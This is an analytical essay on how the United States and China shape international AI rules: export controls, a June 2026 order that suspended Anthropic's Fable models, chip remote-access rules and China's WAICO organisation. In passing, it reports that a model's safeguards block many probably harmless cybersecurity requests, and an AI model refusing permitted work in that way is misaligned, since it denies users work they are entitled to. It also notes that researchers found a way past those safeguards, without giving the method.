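# The United States, China and the rules for AI: the problem of assuming that dominance will last

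## Who makes rules for AI, and by what means

The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) consists of the laws, standards, institutions and habits that determine who may build, sell, use and withhold AI across borders. Together they form an AI order, similar to a trading or monetary order. It is new and incomplete. No single treaty or body governs it, and governments, companies and committees of engineers all contribute to it. The American and Chinese governments matter most, because the strongest systems come from companies under their jurisdiction. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts the two countries' share of the computing power behind the most advanced AI at about ninety per cent and cites an index in which the top fifty models are all American or Chinese.

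A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. It comes from specialised chips, and the largest data centres hold hundreds of thousands of them. Most American developers keep their best models closed, which means that the trained parameters (the numbers that make up the model) stay on machines the developer controls, and customers send in requests over the internet. An open-weight model is one whose parameters the developer publishes so that others can run and change it. This difference matters a great deal for rule-making, because a developer can cut off any customer's access to a closed model at any time, but nobody can switch off a copy of an open-weight model that a customer has already downloaded.

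### A rule against cutting off foreign users

No rule forbids a country that supplies AI models from cutting off foreign users, but events in the summer of 2026 showed who would want one.

On 9 June the American company Anthropic released two versions of one model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for selected partners working on defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government ordered it to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order was prompted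 by a report from Amazon researchers who had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's own tests showed that several weaker models could find the same software flaws. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable came back the next day.

Countries without frontier developers responded by seeking secure access to AI. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that sovereignty requires "unhindered access to AI", according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026). At the G7 summit in France, delegates and the American commerce secretary discussed an exemption for "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies, according to diplomats cited in *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026). The European Union's most senior digital official, Roberto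 Viola, went to Washington with guaranteed access to American chips and models as his first request and came home with nothing, according to *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026). After the models became available again, Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) noted that the Commerce Department had kept the power to withdraw access again.

Washington has reasons to refuse. If a model already on sale proves dangerous, withdrawing it is the quickest remedy. Washington can also use access as a bargaining chip. Woodward and Rogoyski cite the United Arab Emirates, which accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China in return for a position near the frontier of AI.

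Suppose that some years from now the best models are Chinese, and that American banks, hospitals and software firms run on them. An American official would fly to Beijing with Viola's request, and Beijing would have Washington's reasons for turning it down. This is role reversal, in which the state that gained from a rule, or from its absence, becomes the one that loses. The Chinese government has at least considered limiting overseas access to the country's best models, which its officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai in July 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The export controls that its commerce ministry proposed in October cover 23 AI technologies but leave out use through apps, websites and programming interfaces, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*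 (2026). *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reported that an account linked to the state broadcaster soon offered assurance that AI companies could carry on their business as usual. So the Chinese draft leaves open the channel that Washington closed in June, which is about what one would expect from a supplier still winning customers.

To be workable, the rule would need an exception for dangerous models, and most of the bargaining would be over that exception. Even Anthropic, which objected to the order, held that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that they do so under a statute and on technical grounds. With such an exception, the United States might give up less than it fears, and it might later benefit from the agreement if it lost its lead. It might also stay ahead, in which case it would have restricted itself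 for nothing. The rules a leading state should want when it may not stay ahead depend on how likely a reversal is and whether a rule made today would still hold when the reversal came.

### Dominance, and three things easily taken for it

Dominance is a lead large enough that one state can shape the rules and others must adapt to them. A country whose best model is only a few months ahead of anyone else's is not dominant in this sense, because it has little leverage over customers who can get nearly the same thing elsewhere. President Trump's statement to Axios that the United States was "leading everybody by a lot" describes the country's position in a race but does not establish that others must adapt to its rules.

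The June order was a rough test of that, and the result was mixed. Allies adapted by asking for exemptions, and on 25 June, with the controls still in force, the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led initiative on AI supply chains (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). But a Commission spokesman also told Axios that "our sovereign legislation is not up for negotiation", and Carney responded to the cut-off with a call to "build out and diversify". American dominance in supplying the best models evidently did not bring control over European law. That dominance is also incomplete further down the supply chain, since both producer countries depend on foreign lithography machines and Taiwanese chip factories.

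A state can have influence, meaning the ability to change rules that others follow, without leading in AI. Tran (2026) argues in *Brokerage in the Black Box* that South Korea, Singapore and India can do so. Even the developers of frontier models cannot fully explain how the models reach their outputs, and rival powers cannot credibly verify each other's claims about them. People therefore rely on certificates, audits and disclosure procedures, which give authority to whoever runs them. A technically able country on working terms with both Washington and Beijing is well placed to take on that role, but its influence as a broker lasts only while both sides want one.

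Legitimacy is other people's belief that a rule, or the state behind it, deserves to be followed. In *US assertiveness, China's globalism, and the emerging AI governance race*, Davutoğlu reads the AI plans that the two governments published within days of each other in July 2025 as a contest for legitimacy, with China presenting itself as a rule-maker in forums where Western influence is fading. Legitimacy saves a government effort because it can rely on others to comply when nobody is checking. Without it, even a dominant government must keep watching and punishing, and its customers keep looking for ways to stop depending on it.

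A government has five main ways to make rules for people beyond its borders: domestic law, export controls, technical standards, treaties and organisations, and the spread of its products. They differ a good deal in who can use them and in how well they last after the state that used them declines.

### Domestic law with foreign effect

A government can influence AI companies abroad by regulating its own market, because foreign companies that want to do business there must comply. The standard example is the EU's AI Act, which applies to companies in California or Hangzhou that want European customers and puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Companies often find it cheaper to build one product that meets the strictest large market's rules than to build several. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect. A government can also affect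 customers abroad through the suppliers based in its country. In June 2026, according to Axios, American officials' concerns forced the developer OpenAI to release GPT 5.6 in stages, and customers abroad had to accept a decision they had no part in.

The first route is open to any government whose market is too big for suppliers to skip, the second only to one with frontier developers at home. The EU can use the first but hardly the second. Market size usually changes more slowly than technical rank, so a rich country that loses its lead in AI keeps much of this power, at least until foreign suppliers decide that its customers are not worth the trouble. Its rules burden its own firms first. Half of the AI start-ups in a 2022 survey that Tran cites expected the AI Act to slow innovation in Europe.

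### Export controls

An export control is a legal limit on selling or supplying a technology to foreign buyers. Typically the seller must apply for a licence, and the government can grant it, refuse it or attach conditions. American controls on AI began with chips and chipmaking equipment. A later rule extended them to the parameters of closed models, but the US government withdrew it before its main obligations took effect. Legal commentators cited by Woodward and Rogoyski judged the June order to be the first use of export controls against access to a running model.

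Only a state that supplies something others cannot readily get elsewhere can use this means. The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman call such a position a chokepoint. Withholding the supply works within days and needs nobody's consent, but of the five means it depends most directly on the state's lead, and it gives others a reason to end that lead. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread anyway through academic papers and open-source software, and by 2000 Washington had largely dismantled the controls. The United States also deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough for Europe to build Galileo, for China to build BeiDou and for Russia to revive GLONASS, at a combined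 cost of tens of billions of dollars.

The GPS parallel is imperfect because a satellite system is a large one-time expense, whereas a country that wants to stay at the AI frontier must spend more each year than the year before. Woodward and Rogoyski find that no state other than the United States and China is credibly on course to reach that frontier. For most countries, the realistic alternative to American models is therefore a Chinese one, and how long American controls remain effective depends largely on how good Chinese models are. The institutions that run such controls can outlast the advantage they were meant to protect. COCOM, the Western committee that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc, has a successor in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which still covers goods with both civilian and military uses. The precedent set by controls can also last, and a later supplier can cite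 it against the state that set it.

### Technical standards

A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products work together or be tested in the same way. Engineers from companies, governments and universities negotiate most of them in bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization. Compliance is formally voluntary in most cases, but buyers, insurers and regulators then start to ask for it.

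One AI standard is already in draft. After the June episode, Anthropic began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to score jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. Anthropic's proposal has four criteria: how much the technique adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how easily someone could turn it into a weapon, and how easily others could find it. If governments come to rely on such a score to decide when a model is too dangerous to leave online, American companies will have drafted much of the answer to the cut-off question.

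Anyone with competent engineers and the patience for committee work can help set standards, which gives smaller countries an opening, though firms with the leading products have most of the relevant experience. Standards tend to last because products, training and contracts come to depend on them, which makes them expensive for everyone to change. More than half of the world's railway track, for example, still has the gauge that George Stephenson used in northern England in the 1820s. However, that permanence is of limited use to a declining state, and the spread of Stephenson's gauge gave Britain no lasting say over foreign railways.

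### Treaties and organisations

States can also bind themselves by agreement and set up a body to interpret the agreement, check compliance or settle disputes. Any government may propose such a body, as China did with the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), founded in Shanghai in July 2026. Getting states to consent is difficult, and those without the technology want something in return. Stauffacher (2026), in *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, proposes binding rules only for the most extreme dangers, such as loss of human control or help with biological attacks, and only for models that exceed a threshold of 10^26 to 10^27 training operations and show capabilities well beyond earlier models. Below that level there would be voluntary standards, and everything else would be left to national governments.

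Stauffacher doubts that most countries would sign even this much without a promise of access. The model is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for a promise of shared civilian technology. Stauffacher concedes that the model is awkward, because much of the Global South thinks the nuclear powers never properly kept that promise. Those countries would remember this when negotiating a similar bargain over AI.

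Treaties are slow to make, and a strong state can ignore one or leave it, but their advantage for a leader is that they last. Britain and France still hold the permanent Security Council seats, with vetoes, that they obtained in 1945, though few people would award them those seats today. The imagined rule on cut-offs should also be a treaty, because it would protect a leader after a reversal only if it already bound the leader's successor. Congress could pass a law guaranteeing foreigners access to American models, and Europeans would welcome it, but it would place no duty on China if China became the main supplier.

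Reiners thinks an American guarantee of access would calm European fears, which he considers overblown anyway. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude from the GPS story that such assurances are never fully credible, even between long-standing allies. They still recommend negotiated guarantees as one layer of protection alongside others, such as models that a country runs on its own machines. Their reading is safer. A guarantee is worth having, but it would probably not stop Europe from building alternatives.

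### Widespread use of products

People who build on a product adopt its interfaces, terms of service and built-in limits. Fable 5's safeguards, for example, block many requests that touch on cybersecurity, including some that Anthropic knows are probably harmless. A programmer in Lyon or Nairobi therefore works under a restriction that no French or Kenyan legislature voted on. Companies make most of these rules, and governments help their products spread. GPPi's *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026) describes one such effort. The American AI Exports Program aims to create an inventory of full-stack packages from American-led suppliers, covering everything a foreign buyer needs to run AI.

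A country needs products that foreigners want and can afford, but they need not be the best. Reiners rates the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi as comparable to their American counterparts and much cheaper to run. That rating is too generous for cyber work, where a joint British and American assessment in July 2026 found Kimi K3 well behind the leading closed models. Many customers, however, don't need frontier models.

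How long the influence lasts depends on whether the model is closed or open-weight. The supplier of a closed model can revise the limits every week, but loses that power over each customer who leaves. The supplier of an open-weight model gives up most control at release, since users can remove the safeguards, but the copies stay in use whatever later happens to the company or its country. The supplier's government can still withhold the next version.

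This way of making rules also conflicts with export controls. Reiners recounts that in 2025 the Trump administration loosened its limits on Nvidia chips for China because it reasoned that tight limits would give the market to Huawei, Nvidia's Chinese competitor. The same reasoning applies to models and to allies. A government that keeps the right to cut off foreign users gives them a reason to build on something else, and by the summer of 2026 the alternatives included Chinese models that they could download and keep.

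## How the United States tries to shape the rules

The American government is trying to spread American AI as widely as it can while keeping the best chips out of Chinese hands. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, explains how these two aims fit together. The government was still carrying out its main proposals in late 2026. The introduction declares a "race to achieve global dominance" and states, "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards". Economic and military benefits are supposed to follow. An ecosystem here includes models, chips, data centres, applications and the people who build on them.

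### From market share to rules

The plan assumes that a large ecosystem leads to global standards, and its recommendations suggest how this would happen. American companies lead in models, chips and data centres, so the government helps them sell complete systems abroad. Foreign ministries, banks and software firms build on those systems and train their staff to use them. Once enough of them do, other suppliers have to match American specifications, and American delegates to standards bodies can point to products already in wide use. Countries that depend on the technology then stay on the American side, in what the plan calls "an enduring global alliance".

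Better technology brings more sales, but buyers also care about price, speed and reliability. Arbel and Tokson note in *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026) that this gives Chinese developers an opening, because a shortage of computing power has pushed them to build efficient models.

Whether sales then lead to standards depends on how hard it is for customers to switch. The law professors Arbel and Tokson think it is fairly easy because AI products have few network effects. Unlike a telephone, a model does not become much more useful to one customer when others use it too. They admit that there are strong arguments on both sides. Switching hardware is harder. A ministry can move its chatbot to another supplier without much trouble, but a national data centre full of Nvidia chips will run for years, and so will the software written for them. The plan's reasoning is therefore stronger for chips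 than for models, which is a good reason to sell the two together.

The argument is weakest in the step from technical standards to law. A supplier with many users can determine how products connect and how engineers test them, but parliaments still decide what people may do with them. In June 2026 the European Commission joined an American supply-chain initiative but still refused to negotiate over its own legislation. The White House does not seem to rely on market share alone either. The plan tells American diplomats to campaign in international bodies for rules that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and it proposes using tariffs to press allies that sell China what American firms may not.

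The plan also describes American open-weight models as having "geostrategic value" because they could become worldwide standards in parts of business and research. If this reasoning is right, it also applies to the Chinese open-weight models Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi.

### Selling complete systems

Under the plan, the Commerce Department was to invite groups of companies to propose export packages containing hardware, models, software, applications and standards. The Export-Import Bank, the State Department and other agencies would then help close deals that met American security requirements. Commerce is also setting up a single gateway for these exports, described in the International Trade Administration's *National SI Center* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI, which government departments have since adopted.

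In November 2026 Commerce selected 33 consortia, including the software company Salesforce, and promised them priority in export reviews (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026). That promise has value only because Commerce also runs the export controls, so the licensing system has become part of the sales offer. Later that month the department announced that Qatar could import advanced American chips worth tens of billions of dollars (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar*, 2026). The State Department had started a programme in August to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

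Large sales do not necessarily bring influence. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, urged the administration to treat the programme as economic statecraft and to stop using it to approve deals that industry would have made anyway. Their criticism challenges the plan's central reasoning, because a sale of chips to Qatar gives Washington a say over Qatari rules only if Qatar could not easily have bought elsewhere and the agreement requires something in return. Under their earlier bargain, the Emirates did have to limit their cooperation with China.

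### Withholding the chips

Controls on AI chips are older than the plan. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-licensing office, has been tightening them since October 2022, when Joe Biden was president, to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. In January 2025, days before Biden left office, the bureau issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted countries into tiers for chip licences and controlled exports of some models' parameters. Companies and allied governments protested, and in May the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

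The administration then relaxed the controls on China as well. Just Security's *Dueling Strategies for Global AI Leadership* points out that it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, around the time its plan called for stricter controls. Beijing alleged that the chip contained tracking and remote shutdown features and discouraged Chinese companies from using it. The American plan had recommended exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips, which probably added to China's distrust.

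By late 2026 the policy had swung back. A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could still rent them, over the internet, in a data centre in Malaysia or Singapore. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that route. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains how it works:

- Anyone who supplies advanced chips, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
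- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity. About 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, reach that figure. Data centres that work as one count together.
- The requirement also applies when a data centre takes on such customers later. Centres that already served them before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence.
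- Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the final customer is, with an exception for qualifying buyers that have American headquarters.

The threshold is a tiny fraction of what the largest data centres hold. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. The rule came while an alleged espionage scandal around Nvidia was strengthening advocates of tighter controls in Congress.

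The rule also formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the export category for model parameters. Trump thus dropped Biden's worldwide tiers but kept, and has now extended, the policy of denying China computing power. He has also partly returned to Biden's method by requiring five countries that are not adversaries to get permission to buy. A Brazilian cloud company must wait for a licence that its American competitor in São Paulo does not need. This is at odds with the export programme, which might hope to win Brazil as a customer.

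Controls of this kind fail if other countries supply the missing goods. Under the plan, the United States would therefore ask allies to copy its controls and, if they refuse, use the Foreign Direct Product Rule, which extends American licensing to goods made abroad with American technology. The plan also favours agreements among small groups of countries, so that the United States need not rely on treaty bodies alone.

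### Few rules at home, and two orders in June

Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of powerful models to report to the government on safety. Trump revoked it on the first day of his second term. The plan went further and told agencies to find and repeal regulations that hinder AI, and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding federal money. It said the federal government should not interfere with "prudent" state laws but did not define "prudent".

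This programme contains rules of its own. The plan would limit federal purchases of large language models to suppliers whose products are objective and show no "top-down ideological bias", so companies that want government contracts have to consider how officials interpret those terms. It also gave the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation the job of working with developers to test frontier models for national security risks.

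On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that built on such testing. Under the order, developers may voluntarily submit powerful new models to the government thirty days before release. Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, writes that an earlier draft set the period at ninety days. Trump cancelled the signing of that draft hours before it was due to take place and told reporters that he did not want to do anything "that's going to get in the way of that lead".

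Ten days after the voluntary order, the government issued a compulsory one that made Anthropic switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. American developers therefore work under few written rules, and officials have considerable discretion. Under a statute on pre-release testing, Anthropic and its customers in Europe would have known what the government was looking for and how long a review could take. The letter of 12 June specified neither, and Fable stayed offline for nineteen days.

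### "Robust" or "globalist"

Trump's remarks on regulation varied during the autumn. On 13 September he said in Ireland that he wanted to keep the American lead "because whoever wins AI wins", according to ChinaTechNews' *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). On 24 September, before a summit with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, he said he expected no agreement on guardrails and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", which he described as China's position too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). In early November he sounded more open, telling CBS "I don't mind guardrails", so long as they did not put the United States in "a deep second position" behind China. Reuters noted in *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (2026) that he gave no clear idea of how strict they might be.

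On 19 November, Trump told the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen that AI was "almost completely good" but had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then rejected regulation, though reports differ on what kind. *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story published by Business Standard, reports that he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Castillo and Kurtenbach (2026), in *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*, written for the Associated Press, report that he opposed "globalist" efforts to regulate AI. Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı*, also uses the word for "globalist".

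He probably said "globalist", since two of the three reports support that reading and it suits a speech to foreign leaders. It would mean that he accepts guardrails that Washington chooses and refuses those in which foreigners have a say, which is consistent with what he told CBS. "Robust" would have ruled out strict rules at home as well, and so gone back on much of that interview. The "globalist" reading also matches government policy. The remote-access rule, which binds chip suppliers all over the world, came into force on the day of the speech.

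### The case for the approach

A country with the most capable models encounters their dangers first and can repair its own systems before a rival has the same tools. The plan similarly describes the risks in American frontier models as a likely preview of what adversaries will soon possess. For example, the cybersecurity skill of Anthropic's Mythos models prompted the June order on testing, and an American company could decide to give the models to defenders first. If a Chinese company had built such models first, Beijing would have had that choice. Trump argued in September that winning would itself help to deal with the risks, according to the summary in AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026).

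The worry about international bodies is also partly justified. According to the plan, many of them have proposed burdensome regulations or vague codes of conduct, and Chinese companies have tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. A determined government can gain considerable influence in standards committees. International bodies are also slow. New frontier models appear every few months and a treaty usually takes years, so a government that waited for general agreement would have no rules for the models already in use. If the United States kept to a treaty that China secretly broke, it would give up part of its lead for nothing.

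However, the plan's complaint is about both burdensome rules and Chinese influence, and Tech Policy Press' *The US Aims to Win the AI Race* interprets it as more about the rules. If so, part of the objection is that other countries want different rules, and reforming the committees would not change that.

The security that a lead provides may also be brief. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson use this case to argue that a leader who races ahead shows its rivals what works and so speeds them up. They concede that leads in some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the finest circuits on chips, have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories, capital and practical know-how that nobody can copy from a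 published paper. This supports the American government's approach, since its controls aim mainly at chips and the machines that make them. A sensible defender of that approach would rely on hardware for a lasting advantage and expect each lead in models to last only a few months.

### Whether regulation costs the lead

The argument that regulation at home would hand the lead to China has support well beyond the White House. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, has said that the way to beat China is to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. An industry lobbyist cited competition with China to argue against letting each American state write its own AI rules.

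Sheehan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, objects that China narrowed the gap while it had the most extensive and burdensome AI regulations in the world. This is hard to reconcile with Trump's remark to CBS that China had no such restrictions. Since 2021 Beijing has issued more than half a dozen binding national regulations. The most important, from 2023, requires companies to register generative models intended for public use and to test them before release. In the tests, a model must answer thousands of questions on sensitive political and social subjects, at least ninety per cent of them "correctly". When the rule took effect, the best Chinese models were far behind the American ones and seemed likely to fall further back. By early 2025 DeepSeek's work was good enough to cause American technology shares to lose hundreds of billions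 of dollars in value.

This disproves the crude version of the claim, that a country with binding AI rules must fall behind. It doesn't show that the rules had no effect on China's pace. Sheehan reports that some companies waited months for approval and that others gave up generative AI for industrial uses, so China might have caught up sooner without the rules, though this can't be tested. China was also catching up, which is easier than leading, because a follower can see which methods work and can train on the leader's outputs. And its rules mostly restricted the content of models' outputs, so its experience is little guide to the effects of a rule that made developers prove a model safe before training a larger one, which would slow them in a different way.

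Sheehan thinks that capital, talent and computing power matter far more than policy, and he does not credit regulation with China's progress. He adds that American companies have regained some of their advantage over the past year because they have more money and more chips. If he is right, both sides of the argument exaggerate, because the United States would lose little from modest rules and gain little from scrapping them.

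The burden of a particular rule is easier to judge than that of regulation in general. Thirty days of government testing delays a model's release by a month at most, and the developer can train its successor while it waits. Even the ninety-day draft would not have restricted research, though a three-month delay in sales matters when rivals are only months behind. Anthropic lost nineteen days when Fable went offline without warning, more than half the delay that a compulsory thirty-day test would have caused. The evidence so far suggests that fear of losing the lead is a reason to keep tests short and predictable rather than to go without them.

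### Where the policy assumes that the lead will last

Parts of American policy would make sense even if the United States were about to lose its lead. *America's AI Action Plan* calls for more domestic chip factories and more electricity, and its online summary acknowledges that American energy capacity has stagnated since the 1970s while China has rapidly expanded its grid. The plan also tells officials to examine Chinese models for hidden weaknesses and to track how widely Americans use foreign AI. It evidently allows for the possibility that China could win the race.

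The policy on international rules takes much less account of the possibility that American dominance will end. Customers will stay in an American alliance only if they still prefer American products when their chips wear out and their contracts expire. The remote-access rule hurts Chinese companies only while they cannot get comparable chips from Huawei or another domestic supplier. Once they can, it would mainly inconvenience data centres in places such as Singapore and São Paulo. Testing before release works because the companies with the most capable models are American and on good enough terms with the government to cooperate. If a Chinese company made the most capable model, American officials would probably not see it until it went on sale.

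Refusing global rules is the riskiest part of the American approach. It leaves Washington free to decide who gets American chips and models, but with no rules to invoke if it ever has to buy from China. The plan would have officials check foreign models for hidden weaknesses, but its chapter on diplomacy proposes nothing to stop a foreign supplier from cutting off American users. The policy is meant to prevent the United States from ever depending on Chinese suppliers. Yet under the plan's own assumptions, adversaries will have today's American capabilities "in the near future", and an alliance built on those capabilities will endure. Both assumptions can hold only if customers stay after the technical gap has closed, which is much more likely for data centres than for models.

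## How China tries to shape the rules

Since 2023, the Chinese government has called for international AI rules that give every country a say and stop any supplier from shutting the others out. It has done so in initiatives, plans and speeches, and in July 2026 it founded an international organisation to pursue this goal. Chinese companies trailed their American rivals throughout this period and could not freely buy the best chips, so Beijing had clear reasons to want such rules. China also sells AI abroad, and much of what it proposes would help it sell more.

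### From a statement of principles to an organisation

Xi Jinping put forward the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Two of its principles became the basis for what followed, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, an account by SESEC, a European project that follows standardisation in China. The first is respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI. The second is that AI should be a global public good, which countries develop under the United Nations so that poorer ones do not fall further behind. In 2024 Beijing added a plan for "capacity-building", which means help with training, equipment and expertise.

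China released an action plan at Shanghai's annual World AI Conference on 26 July 2025. The plan opens by calling AI "an international public good that benefits mankind", in the translation of Xinhua's *China’s Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). At the same conference, Premier Li Qiang proposed the organisation that became WAICO. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) reports that Xi took the proposal to the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit in South Korea that November and said he wanted the organisation to promote cooperation on development strategies, governance rules and technical standards.

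China's State Council Information Office then published *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026), a white paper on the international order as a whole. Its main argument, according to a summary by Xinhua (2026), is that the "law of the jungle" is undermining the rule of law between states, and that the remedy is a system that upholds the UN Charter and gives the Global South more of a voice. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the paper as balancing global ambitions with financial restraint, which also fairly describes what China has offered on AI.

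A month later Xi spoke at the Shanghai conference in person for the first time. In his speech (*Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, 2026), he said AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country" and urged governments to "recognize the important role of the United Nations" and agree on a common framework soon. He asked them to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint that closely fits American chip controls. He also spoke of the need to "forestall loss of control". Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies writes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* that she knows of no earlier occasion when he raised that risk specifically for AI.

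A foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, went further on access in October, saying that every country has the right to "possess the foundational capabilities for independent AI ...", according to Xinhua's *China welcomes more countries to explore pathways for AI capacity-building cooperation* (2026). Such a right means little unless somebody has a duty to sell the chips, and Guo did not say who has that duty. "Sovereignty" is similarly ambiguous. To a government that depends on foreign models it means protection from a sudden cut-off like the one in June 2026, while to a government that censors its own citizens it means that outsiders should not interfere. Beijing can offer both with the same word, which helps explain why its proposals appeal to such different governments.

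China's emphasis on the UN is also convenient, because the UN is a good place for it to negotiate. African and Asian states carry a lot of weight in the General Assembly, where China has many friends and the United States is often in the minority. Chinese diplomats may still sincerely believe in the UN.

### Who joined WAICO

Twenty-nine governments signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July, as recorded in Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC groups the 37 by region, counting Russia under Asia:

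| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed on 30 or 31 July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Republic of the Congo, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
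| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By 9 November the number of founding members had risen to 38, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 9, 2026*, 2026).

None of the 37 signatories is a member of the G7 or the European Union. India did not sign either, although the other four members of BRICS before its recent enlargement did. In South-East Asia, Singapore, the Philippines and Thailand did not sign, even though the Thai prime minister spoke at the conference. A Chinese scientific exchange centre cited by SESEC estimates that the 37 cover nearly half of the world's territory and population. China's 1.4 billion people make up a large part of that population.

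Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China told DigiChina that she would not believe the effort was gaining real traction until a broader range of countries had signed. What the members can do is perhaps more important than how varied they are. Most have little AI industry of their own, so WAICO in practice brings together one large supplier and about three dozen customers. That makes China by far the strongest member, even though it may be the weaker party in its dealings with Washington.

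### What the agreement contains

The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes WAICO as "an independent intergovernmental international organization". It follows the purposes of the UN Charter but, as Caixin Global notes, stands outside the UN system, so the General Assembly has no say over its budget or staff. In 2025 Beijing was already presenting the proposed body as a "useful supplement" to the UN, according to Pandaily's *China Proposes “World AI Cooperation Organization” at WAIC 2025*. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative. In a remark that also applies to China, he added that governing AI could not be left to a handful of countries or companies, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

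Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. The organisation deals only with civilian AI. Its tasks are to match members that need AI technology with members that can supply it, support training, encourage open-source development, and "align and coordinate" members' strategies, governance rules and technical standards. A Council of all members makes decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council needs two thirds of members present to decide. It seeks consensus first, and if that fails, a proposal passes with two thirds of those present and voting. With 38 members, the quorum would be 26, of whom 18 could pass a proposal. China has one vote, and the voting rule gives it no veto.

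The clearest obligations of WAICO members concern money and withdrawal. Members pay annual contributions on a scale that borrows from the Universal Postal Union, which sorts countries into classes and charges the poorest least. A member that wants to leave must give at least a year's notice and must still pay what it already owes. WAICO may also accept money from companies, individuals and other governments if the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. It may also earn revenue from joint projects.

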